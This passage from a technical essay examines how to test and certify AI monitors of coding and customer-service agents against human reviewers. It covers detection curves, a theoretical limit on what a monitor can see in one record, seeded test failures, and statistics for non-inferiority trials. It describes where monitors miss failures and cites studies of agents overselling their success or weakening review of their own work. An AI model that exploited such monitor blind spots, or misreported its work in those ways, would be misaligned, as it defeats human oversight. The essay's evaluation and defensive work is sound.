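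### Testing the candidates

**Severity.** *Announcing Watcher Live*, which presents Apollo Research's commercial monitor for coding agents, describes a severity scale from 1 to 10 that measures how far an action takes things out of the user's control. Installing a well-known package that the task didn't mention rates a 3, reading a password file for no good reason a 5, and exposing the passwords a 9. The rating requires judgment because it depends on what the user authorized, who is affected and whether anyone can undo the damage. One of Apollo's scientists labeled more than 100 steps by hand, and AI models that agreed well with those labels then rated the rest.

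The monitor caught 92.9% of failures of severity 8 to 10, including every 9 and 10, so all the misses were 8s. The catch rate appears to rise with severity, but this is partly because the monitor itself rates severity and blocks anything it scores at 6 or more, and because Apollo tuned it on these evaluations.

In one system where nobody had linked severity to detection, serious defects still went unflagged. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations. In another batch, serious problems with money, orders and safeguards dominated the confirmed defects, and the gate again failed to flag several recurring ones.

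Serious failures may be harder to notice on average than minor ones, because people quickly fix the serious ones that set off alarms. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) make this argument about the software that connects applications to AI models, but they base it on only five cases.

**Length.** Zhang and colleagues also sorted defects by how much of the conversation a reader needs to recognize them. The AI judge did best on defects visible in a single turn, such as a reply in the wrong language, and caught almost none that required the whole session. But its notes often identified the problem. Of 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, 113 were filed under "brand voice", and the gate did not use the judge's scores. Some of the apparent effect of length therefore came from faults in how the system handled the judge's output.

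The total length of a record is easy to measure but predicts little. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared failed and successful runs by a customer-service agent. A failed run was longer than a successful one 74% of the time in airline tasks, but only 46% of the time in retail tasks, slightly below chance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges take a long series of actions as a sign that the agent finished the job, so they may even detect fewer failures in longer records.

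The share of the record that a failure occupies is often undefined. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent stopped before the work was done, so the failure has no particular place in the record.

**Expert time.** METR found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easily a monitor spots an agent doing it on the side. The test had only nine side tasks, and the time needed to do a task may differ a lot from the time an expert needs to find it. Using the time to find it as the size has a worse flaw, because that time is itself a measurement of human detection. The human curve would automatically have the right shape, while the monitor's might not. A failure that no expert ever found would also have no size.

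*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI reviewers of patches, which are proposed code changes. One patch was supposed to make a program reject any value other than true or false. It included a sensible-looking check and a test, but Python treats 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. On a small set of patches, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects when it was given only the patch, and a smaller model accepted all nine patches that left something out. When GPT-4.1 was also given the official test results, it judged all 122 patches in a separate set correctly.

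The test results made the defects easier to see but no more harmful. Strength of evidence is therefore the best predictor of detection among these candidates, but it depends on both the failure and the record the monitor reads, so a failure's size by this measure changes when the monitor is given more to read. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a monitor that followed coding agents as they worked caught 18.2% of failures, and 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements.

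Testers can grade the evidence of a failure by which mechanical checks expose it, without asking an overseer. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they deleted one necessary piece from each of 34 correct patches. If the piece is an imported library, a routine automatic check will detect the deletion. If it is the branch that handles one unusual input, the program still runs, and only a test of that input reveals the gap.

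### Grave but faint

Severity matters to the buyer and evidence drives detection, so a test should record both. Suppose that testers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, s, and for strength of evidence, e, and that an invented monitor follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = −5 + e + 0.2·s

| | Faint evidence (e = 3) | Strong evidence (e = 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor failure (s = 3) | 20% | 97% |
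| Grave failure (s = 9) | 45% | 99% |

The monitor catches nearly all obvious minor failures but misses more than half of the serious failures that are not obvious.

Now suppose the testers record only severity, and the case writers made more severe failures more obvious, so that e equals s in every case. The formula becomes −5 + 1.2·s, and a90 is (2.197 + 5) / 1.2, or about 6. The developer could honestly report 90% detection from severity 6 upwards. But if all real failures have an evidence rating of 3, the monitor will catch 31% of them at severity 6 and only 50% at severity 10, so there is no a90 anywhere on the scale.

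With two variables, a90 is a line instead of a point:

e = 7.2 − 0.2·s

A failure of severity 10 needs an evidence rating of at least 5.2 to have a 90% chance of detection, while a failure of severity 1 needs at least 7.0. To estimate how this threshold changes with severity, testers have to deliberately write severe failures with weak evidence and minor failures with strong evidence. If the severity and evidence ratings have a correlation of 0.95 across the test, the standard errors of their slopes are roughly three times what they would be with no correlation.

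Two ratings still can't capture every difference between kinds of failure. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the bugs that AI agents reported in 20 software projects with those the maintainers fixed over 18 months. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up about 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code to handle a supported kind of input made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. These percentages are shares of what each group found, and maintainers meet many bugs simply by using the software, so the percentages aren't detection rates. They do suggest that the human might be better at catching one type of failure and the monitor another, which a pooled curve would hide. At the handbook's minimum of 60 cases per curve, separate curves for five types need 300 cases, or somewhat fewer if the types can share a slope.

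### What one record can show

Some failures leave no evidence in the transcript. Suppose an assistant that serves many customers tells one of them, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." If the address belongs to someone else, the assistant has leaked private data, but the transcript would look the same if the address were the customer's own.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the limit that this puts on any monitor. Let P0 be the probability distribution of records when the agent behaves properly, and P1 the distribution when it fails. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart they are:

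TV = the largest value of P1(A) − P0(A), over all possible sets A of records

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record.

Any monitor that reads a single record amounts to a set A of records that it flags. Its detection rate d is P1(A) and its false-alarm rate f is P0(A), so d − f can't exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone:

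balanced accuracy = (d + 1 − f) / 2 = 1/2 + (d − f)/2 ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly those records that are more probable under failure. A more capable model can't exceed this limit, and neither can a person who has only the same record to go on.

The same inequality can be written as d ≤ f + TV, which is more useful for a certificate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a TV of 0.3, no monitor can detect more than 30.5% of the failures. Detecting 90% of them at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.895.

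Xu tested nine language models on leaks of this kind. The test used 40 types of personal data, each with four equally plausible values, and chance decided which value belonged to the customer. TV was therefore exactly zero, and the models scored about 50%, the best possible score. Xu then raised TV in steps by making some leaks absurd, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program got every case right, while the models averaged 60.9%.

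Most of that shortfall arose because the models didn't know what to look for. Xu added one sentence telling them to check whether the value was of the right kind, and the average for the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was zero, the sentence made no difference, as the theorem requires. The nine models go up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so current monitors may well use more of the evidence, but the limit still applies to them.

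Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found a similar gap between the evidence in a record and the evidence that a monitor uses. AI agents wrote programs for several tasks, along with checks meant to detect when a program stopped working. In an arcade game, the checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed 69% of failures. When the instructions explained that only a broken check would call the agent back, new checks missed 6%.

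A second run can provide evidence that the first lacks. In Xu's experiment, the second run repeated the customer's request with a different customer's data in the system. If the answer changed, the change must have come from that other customer's data. The table shows balanced accuracy when TV for a single record was zero.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
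| --- | --- | --- |
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models imagined the second run, they guessed its answer correctly 1.2% of the time, far below the 25% expected from picking one of the four values at random.

Two runs can also agree by coincidence. With four possible values, this hides a quarter of the leaks, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 87.5%. It approaches 100% with eight runs. The models came within about a point of these figures when they compared only the piece of data that the customer had asked for, but that comparison caught only 1.4% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because a language model rarely words things the same way twice. A second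 run also requires a safe place to repeat the action. For a payment or the deletion of a production database, someone has to build a copy of the system first.

For code, a new test can serve as the second run, but a monitor that has to write its own tests gets much weaker evidence than one with the official results. When Guo and colleagues tried this with AI-written tests, 82% of the patches that failed a test were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were correct.

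A human overseer may have evidence that the monitor lacks. The customer in the example knows their own address and will spot the leak at once. A certificate should therefore list what the monitor and the person can each see. If a failure can't be detected from the monitor's record, either the person should remain responsible for catching it or it should count against the monitor.

### Three sources of test cases

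**Real incidents** have realistic causes and records, but they are few and testers can't choose their sizes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) collected 22 failures of one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. They had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70% were eventually noticed by a person reading the output. The collection lacks failures that were still unnoticed, which are the ones a new monitor would most need to catch.

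Researchers can find more test cases by searching ordinary records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes using AI judges to search 8,600 real transcripts for agents that oversold their success or weakened the review of their own work. Such a search finds only what the judges can recognize, so a developer who used the results to test a similar monitor would overestimate its detection rate.

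**Seeded failures** are the closest match to the manufactured cracks used in industrial tests. The set behind Watcher Live has 1,965 agent actions from 900 coding sessions, with failures inserted into real sessions at every level of severity. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes how Apollo also used inserted failures to test Anthropic's permission monitor. Because testers know what they inserted, the label doesn't depend on anyone finding the failure. They can also choose the sizes of the failures, which lets them place cases where the curve is steep.

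It is hard to make the insertion look natural. The editing model sometimes invented the output of a command that the agent had never run, and Apollo Research filtered out records that seemed implausible. Subtler traces could survive such a filter. Any trace that appears only in the seeded records raises TV above its value in real use, so a monitor could score higher in the test than is possible in practice. Testers can fix this by having the same model make harmless changes to the control records. Apollo's set does roughly this, because its benign cases come from the same process. Testers still need unedited records to measure the false-alarm rate.

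**Fully synthetic cases** give testers the most control. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) has 3,010 of them and pairs each kind of misbehavior with a harmless counterpart. Xu could set TV exactly only because every record was artificial. But synthetic cases may lack what makes real ones hard, as when simple notches stand in for cracks in simulated X-rays, and their flaws are difficult to spot. In Xu's first version, two advanced AI judges approved all 40 types of data. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance just by picking that value. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

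The choice of model that writes the synthetic text can affect test results. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by how far their wording was from that of successful runs. This score ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 80.5% of the time when GPT-4o played the customer, and 54.7% of the time when a different model did.

Seeding failures into real records is probably the best basis for a POD curve. Real incidents can then be used to check the curve. If a monitor does much worse on them than the curve predicts, the curve was based on the wrong cases. GovAI likewise says that companies' tests with synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

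### When the answer key lists only what people found

Every test needs a reference standard, an answer key that lists which cases contain a failure. If the key includes only failures that people have already found, it can make a better monitor look worse than a person. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which a person finds 60 and the monitor finds 70, with 50 in common. If the key contains only the person's 60, the person scores 100% and the monitor 83%, and the 20 failures that only the monitor found count as false alarms.

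Such a key can also make the monitor look better than it is, because the failures people find tend to be the easy ones. For example, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 breast cancers. Radiologists had found 949 of them at screening, and the other 305 came to light between screenings. An AI system gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of the cancers found at screening but only 40.0% of the others, or 79.9% overall. A study that used only the first group would have overstated the system's detection rate by nearly 13 percentage points. Two of six studies compared in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* had used only cancers found at screening.

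Follow-up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* notes that women flagged only by the AI got no further tests. Some of the AI's apparent false alarms may have been undetected cancers.

Code review has the same problem. In *PROBE*, a panel of AI judges, which mostly agreed with a human grader, confirmed about 85% of the agents' findings as real bugs, but fewer than 9% matched the answer key of bugs that maintainers had fixed. The key only includes bugs fixed within 18 months, so Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs that maintainers will fix within five to ten years would score only 26% to 47%. The key also contains errors. A hand check of 100 entries rejected 12 and an AI check rejected 17, with only 6 in common.

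Official solutions are not a reliable answer key either. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which AI reviewers had rejected a patch that the benchmark counted as correct. In 24 of them the reviewer had identified a real defect, and 18 of those defects were also in the official fix, though some defects were outside what the patch was meant to fix. Correcting such labels can greatly change the share of rejections that count as false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates that if one program in ten were defective, 59.2% of an AI reviewer's rejections would be of correct code based on labels that had already been audited, but only 34.7% based on the rates after further adjudication.

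The best protection is an answer key that depends on neither the person nor the monitor. Cao and colleagues counted a program as failing if it lost more than half of its original score, and they fixed the list of failures before comparing any detectors. Where there is no outcome like this to measure, experts can judge every case that the person or the monitor flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing who flagged what.

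That sample gives a poor estimate of missed failures when failures are rare. If experts read 300 unflagged cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged cases contain one. In a million such cases, that still allows for almost 10,000 missed failures, when the true total might be 100. Testers can therefore use ordinary traffic to measure false alarms, but they need seeded failures to measure detection.

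### Failures that react to the test

Unlike a crack under inspection, an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. Seeding avoids part of this problem because testers edit the record after the agent has acted, so the agent can't respond to the test. The monitor's detection rate on seeded failures is valid provided the monitor doesn't recognize the test and flag cases more readily than usual. Mixing seeded cases into ordinary traffic at a low rate makes that less likely.

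Nobody knows whether an agent's own failures will resemble the seeded ones. Xu notes a similar limit on second runs, which certify what an agent did in those runs but not what it is disposed to do elsewhere. A certifier can state that a particular monitor, with a particular record and threshold, catches 90% of deletions or data leaks that leave evidence of at least a given strength. To claim that the monitor will catch 90% of an agent's future failures, the certifier must also assume how often those failures will leave weaker evidence, which no number of seeded cases can establish.

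## How would a trial show that the monitor is at least as good as the human?

Seeded failures and a sound answer key let testers score a monitor. To claim that the monitor can replace a person, they also have to score the person on the same failures and decide in advance how much worse the monitor may do and still pass. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority trial. They run one when a new drug has another advantage over the standard drug, such as being easier to take, and so only needs to work about as well.

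"About as well" has to be defined by a number, because no finite trial can show that two detection rates are exactly equal. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls this number the margin. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate minus the human's, and the monitor passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the interval must lie above −5, so an interval from −3 to +6 passes and one from −8 to +9 fails, although both are centered close to zero.

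The test deliberately has only a lower limit. An equivalence test would also require the interval to stay below +5, so a monitor could fail by being much better than the person.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a human and a monitor judge the same 50 failures. Both catch 31, the human alone catches 9, the monitor alone catches 4, and both miss 6. The human's catch rate is 80% and the monitor's is 70%. The usual significance test gives p = 0.17, so the developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from the monitor being about 24 points worse to 4 points better. The monitor could plausibly miss 24 more of every 100 failures than the human, which would make it a poor replacement.

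Accepting "no significant difference" as proof would reward developers for running tiny trials, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. With 500 failures in the same proportions, the interval would be about −14 to −6, and the monitor would be clearly worse than the human.

Sloppy work has a similar effect. If someone labels many test cases wrongly, or if all the failures are so blatant that any reviewer would catch them, the human and the monitor will get similar scores however different they are. EMA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. A drug trial can check this by giving a third group a placebo. The equivalent here would be a deliberately weak monitor, such as a filter for a short list of dangerous words. If the filter passes too, the failures were too easy and the trial has to start again with harder ones.

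### Which human?

A certifier could compare the monitor with a typical user, a trained reviewer or the best available expert. When a trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, the EMA usually wants the comparator to be the best available treatment. Applied strictly, that standard would require comparing the monitor with the expert. But if the monitor will take over approval prompts that ordinary users now click through, it replaces the typical user, and comparing it with that user is honest as long as the certificate says so. A company that makes this comparison has not shown that the monitor can replace an expert.

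The choice of which humans to compare the monitor with can decide the result. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, published in 2023, compared eight commercial AI systems with 204 radiologists from 11 countries. The radiologists detected 91% of the abnormal images and the AI systems detected 71%. The radiologists were also more accurate overall on mammograms, but the AI was non-inferior to the least experienced of them, so a seller could quote either result.

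The human reviewers in the trial should work at their normal pace, see what they normally see, read their usual share of transcripts, and encounter failures about as rarely as they do on the job. Nearly any monitor that reads every transcript will catch more failures than a reviewer who reads one in a thousand, but it may still be worse than the reviewer on each transcript. The trial should therefore report how the two compare on both total failures caught and performance per transcript.

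Researchers who use language models to label data have already developed formal tests for whether a model can replace a human labeler. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) takes each human in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining humans about as well as that person does. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the humans. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with a typical labeler by replacing one randomly chosen human label per item with the model's and measuring how much agreement falls. Omar, Dror and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets. Models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

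These tests measure agreement with people, so they suit tasks where human judgment defines the right answer, such as rating how helpful a reply is, but not planted failures. In Anthropic's trial, about 86% of testers approved the dangerous command. A monitor that also approved it could pass these tests, and would score higher than one that blocked it.

### How much worse may the monitor be?

The margin should be based on the harm that extra misses would do. A margin of 5 points means accepting up to 5 more misses for every 100 failures. That would raise misses from 40 to 45 if the human catches 60% of failures, but from 2 to 7, more than triple, if the human catches 98%. For a very good human overseer, it is safer to state the margin as a percentage increase in misses. A limit of 50% more misses would allow the 98% overseer's replacement a margin of 1 point.

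A poor human overseer creates the opposite problem. If the human catches only 13.6%, a monitor that never flags anything would pass with a margin of 14 points. The EMA says the margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective treatment that doctors still accept.

The draft guideline also strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the trial, because nobody can then be sure that the results didn't influence it. A company may not choose a wide margin simply because it can't afford a trial large enough for a narrow one. It should instead admit that it can't show non-inferiority.

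Calderon and colleagues set a margin that lets a model be somewhat worse than a person because it is so much cheaper. The EMA rejects this for drugs at the planning stage and wants companies to demonstrate a drug's other advantages separately. The drug rule seems better for safety monitors, because the company proposing the margin would save the reviewer's salary but often would not be the one harmed by a missed failure.

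### Letting both judge the same cases

In a paired design, the human and the monitor judge the same failures. Every failure then belongs in one of four groups: both caught it (a), only the monitor did (b), only the human did (c), or neither did (d). With n failures in all, the difference in detection rates is

(b − c) / n

Cases on which the two agree cancel out. A common formula for the 95% interval is

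(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, found by simulation that the formula works poorly for small trials. The worst results came when the new test never caught anything that the old one missed. With 30 pairs and a new test that was worse by exactly the margin, a statistical test based on this formula wrongly passed the new test 18.7% of the time instead of 5%. Tango's method, which recalculates the scatter assuming the new test is worse by the margin, passed it 4.4% of the time. At a margin of zero, this method becomes McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results.

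Tango's method also works for a trial in which the monitor and the human never disagree. Even then, the trial must include at least 52 failures for the monitor to pass at a margin of 5 percentage points with a one-sided error rate of 5%.

Usually they do disagree, and the share of disagreements, D, largely determines how many failures the trial needs. If the two detection rates are truly equal,

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · D / margin²

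Here z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of passing a monitor that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an equally good monitor an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power. With 20% of cases judged differently and a margin of 5 points, the result is

n = 2.487² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 495 failures

| Share judged differently | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
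| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 62 | 248 | 1,546 |
| 20% | 124 | 495 | 3,092 |
| 40% | 248 | 990 | 6,183 |

Pairing means the trial needs far fewer failures. If the human and the monitor judged different sets and each caught 80%, each set would need about 792 failures.

The required trial size depends even more on the assumption that the monitor and the human have equal detection rates. The trial needs about 123 failures if the monitor is actually 5 percentage points better, but about 1,370 if it is 2 points worse, which the margin allows.

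Drug regulators tolerate less error. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) allows a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the required sample size from 495 to 628. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* describes a planned trial of a new ultrasound scan that uses the same limit, with a margin of 5 percentage points, and assumes 10% disagreement. The plan calls for 350 patients, slightly more than the 314 that the simple formula gives.

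All these numbers are counts of independent failures. When cases come in related groups, such as rewordings of one attack, the trial's power depends mainly on the number of groups. *Power and sample size requirements for non-inferiority* (Nam, 2011) found this for paired trials.

### False alarms have to pass too

A monitor that blocks everything would pass any trial that measured only detection. The trial therefore needs a second comparison on harmless cases, with its own margin, and the monitor has to pass both. This is normal in medicine. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes guidelines that recommend judging a diagnostic test on sick and healthy people together, so that the test succeeds only if it succeeds in both groups.

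*Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) compared an AI system with the average of four human readers. The system's detection rate for dark areas around tooth roots, a possible sign of infection, was 68 percentage points higher. Its specificity (the share of healthy cases it did not flag) was non-inferior at a margin of 5 points fixed beforehand, so the system passed for that finding. It showed non-inferiority only in specificity for leftover roots and only in detection for fillings, so neither result would be enough to justify replacing the human readers.

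A margin of 5 percentage points is much too wide for an AI agent's harmless actions, because it would allow 50,000 extra false alarms per million actions. A margin of 1 point would still allow 10,000, but it is possible to test. If the monitor and the human disagree on 4% of harmless cases, the formula shows that the trial needs about 2,470 harmless cases.

Requiring the monitor to pass both tests also lowers its chance of success. With 80% power for each test, an equally good monitor passes both 64% of the time. Raising the power of each to 90% increases this to 81%, but the trial then needs about 690 failures and 3,430 harmless cases. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, warn that such calculations rely on uncertain guesses, including the share of cases on which the monitor and human disagree. A pilot with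 about 100 failures would give a rough estimate of that share.

The alternative is to set the monitor's threshold so that its false-alarm rate equals the human's, and compare only their detection rates. Several mammography studies have done this, but *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* points out that they matched the AI to different groups of readers, which makes their results hard to compare. One of these studies chose its thresholds on British training data and applied them to a separate American set. Using separate data is good practice because a threshold tuned on the test cases will look better than it is.

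### Comparing whole curves

An a90 describes only one point on a POD curve. In an invented example, the human and the monitor both have an a90 of 6, but the log odds of a hit rise by 0.6 per unit of size for the human and by 1.2 for the monitor.

| Size | Human | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45% | 7% |
| 4 | 73% | 45% |
| 6 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% |

The curves cross at size 6. The monitor is slightly better above that size and much worse below it, by as much as 41 points near size 3. The monitor and the human would look equal on a certificate that reported only a90, and a trial with mostly large failures would favor the monitor.

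Möllenhoff, Dette and Bretz (2019), in *Equivalence tests for binary efficacy-toxicity responses*, developed a test for this situation. They wanted to know whether two drugs have similar effects at every dose, and their dose-response curve has the same formula as a POD curve. The test looks at the largest gap between the two curves anywhere in the range:

1. Fit both curves and find the largest gap.
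2. Fit them again, this time forcing the largest gap to equal the margin exactly. This gives the most plausible pair of curves that should just fail.
3. Simulate many trials from that pair, and find the largest gap in each.
4. Declare the drugs equivalent if the real gap is smaller than all but 5% of the simulated ones.

To adapt this test to a monitor, an analyst would count only gaps in the human's favor. The original test assumes that each drug goes to different patients, so the analyst would also have to change the simulation to keep the monitor's and the human's verdicts on each failure together. A starting point is Möllenhoff and colleagues' model of two related yes-or-no outcomes in the same patient. They use it for a drug's benefit and side effects, and require both to stay within their margins at every dose.

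They consider margins of 10 to 20 points reasonable for whole curves, citing American drug guidance. Those margins are loose for a safety monitor, but the largest gap between the curves is a demanding measure. It often falls where the curves are steep and the data are thin, so a margin of 5 points would require a very large trial. A certifier could leave out the sizes too small to matter. If the monitor will run in thousands of copies, the certifier might also compare a low percentile of each curve instead of the average, as quantile POD does in metal inspection.

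### How many people should take part?

The trial needs more than a few reviewers to represent the people whose work the monitor would take over. Suppose reviewers' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 5 reviewers then has a standard error of 4.5 points from the choice of reviewers alone, and extra test cases won't reduce it. With the margin, error and power used above, the trial needs at least 25 reviewers, even if each judges an unlimited number of failures.

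*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes how makers of medical imaging software deal with this through multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several clinicians interpret a shared set of images. If every reader judges every case, the analyst can tell whether errors come from weak readers or hard cases.

That requires a lot of human review for AI agents. If 25 reviewers each judge 495 failures, they make more than 12,000 judgments, and if 1 case in 100 is a failure, each reviewer has to get through 49,500 cases. Testers who want failures to stay rare have to give each reviewer only a few failures. In Anthropic's trial, each person got just one.

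### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the trial in August 2026, when it announced that its permission monitor, auto mode, would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The monitor judged the same commands.

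Anthropic gives the two totals and the two kinds of disagreement. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The difference is (800 − 6) / 1,053, or 75.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 72.7 to 78.1. The monitor did far better, so interpreting this result doesn't require a non-inferiority margin.

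Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The human rate of 13.6% therefore depends partly on when the commands appeared. If they had all come late, it would have been nearer 5%, which may better reflect a long working day. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers. For example, those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least.

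The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If either the tester or the monitor could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

Part of the reason is that people missed the same commands as the monitor. Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or 5.2%. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116, and chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. Some commands may have looked harmless to everyone. A few may really have been fairly harmless, in which case the monitor and the testers were right to let them through.

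The testers caught so little that, even without this overlap, they would have raised detection only to about 90.5%. The usual argument for layered defenses is that a second layer catches much of what the first one missed, but this assumes that whoever does the second check is paying attention.

### What the trial supports

The programmer Simon Willison accepted the main conclusion the day after Anthropic published it, writing that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

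The conclusion seems sound for blatantly dangerous commands and people working through routine prompts. It could be wrong only if real users caught almost seven times as many such commands as the testers did. Real users have the advantage of knowing which database holds the customer records, and they have a project of their own to protect, which the testers did not. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful, and nothing in the evidence on approval prompts suggests that ordinary users catch anywhere near 89%.

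The trial is much weaker as evidence about other failures. All the commands were clearly dangerous, so it measures only the easy end of the POD curve and gives no a90 for the human or the monitor. Harder commands would probably narrow the gap between them. Someone who approves without reading misses obvious and subtle commands alike, so the human detection rate, already low, would not fall much, while the monitor's could fall well below 89%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an earlier independent test with deliberately ambiguous cases, found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported.

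The published comparison also leaves out false alarms. Testers answered many ordinary prompts before and after the dangerous one, so the data for the human side may well exist. Without false-alarm rates, the 89% and the 13.6% might reflect very different thresholds. A monitor that blocked 89% of all actions, safe or dangerous, would have produced the same totals. Auto mode clearly doesn't do that, since it would be unusable, but a certificate needs to state the false-alarm rate.

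It's also unclear how precise the 89% is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If every command was different, the 95% interval is about 87% to 91%. If there were only 50 commands, each shown to about 21 testers, the monitor effectively faced about 50 cases, and the interval would be more like 77% to 95%. The wider interval would hardly affect the comparison with the testers, but it would matter to a buyer who needs at least 85%.

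Anthropic had a stake in the result because it sells Claude Code. It also paid for the study and published the results in a product announcement, with no margin or analysis plan fixed in advance that readers can check. Bias is less of a concern because an outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, and because a 75-point difference is hard to produce by choosing a favorable analysis. It is easier to produce by choosing favorable commands, and an outside group could test for this by repeating the trial with commands it chose itself.

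Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with the trial, in which human review added only 0.6 points, if the recommended reviewer is someone who knows the system and stops to examine one important change. The trial didn't test that kind of reviewer, so it can't show that the monitor is good enough to replace them.

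### Equal averages can hide different misses

A monitor can also match the human's detection rate and still miss failures that the human used to catch. The difference (b − c)/n is zero when the human and the monitor each catch 1% of all failures that the other misses, but also when each catches 20%. In the second case, replacing the human turns one failure in five from caught to missed.

Code and data reviews suggest that large differences of this kind are realistic. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, review 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students. They compared the results with combined reviews from about five fellow students and the instructor. On average, the agents raised between 32% and 36% of the problems that the people had raised. The differences between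 agents were not statistically significant (p = 0.36), but this doesn't show that the agents were equal.

The averages were close, but the agents found different problems. In one semester, an agent with a reviewing checklist based on advice from a published paper criticized students in about 13 of 16 projects for not comparing their model with a simpler one. The agent without extra instructions never raised this as a major problem. But it was the only reviewer, human or AI, to notice that one group had changed its disease model in the code without rebuilding it, so the group almost certainly never ran the new version.

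People and AI differed even more. People raised 271 problems that none of the four agents found, and more than half of these concerned how the students interpreted their statistics or whether their argument was coherent. The agent without extra instructions found six or seven major problems per project that no person had mentioned, many of them bugs that produced wrong numbers without an error message. Lee and colleagues checked several of these by hand and confirmed them.

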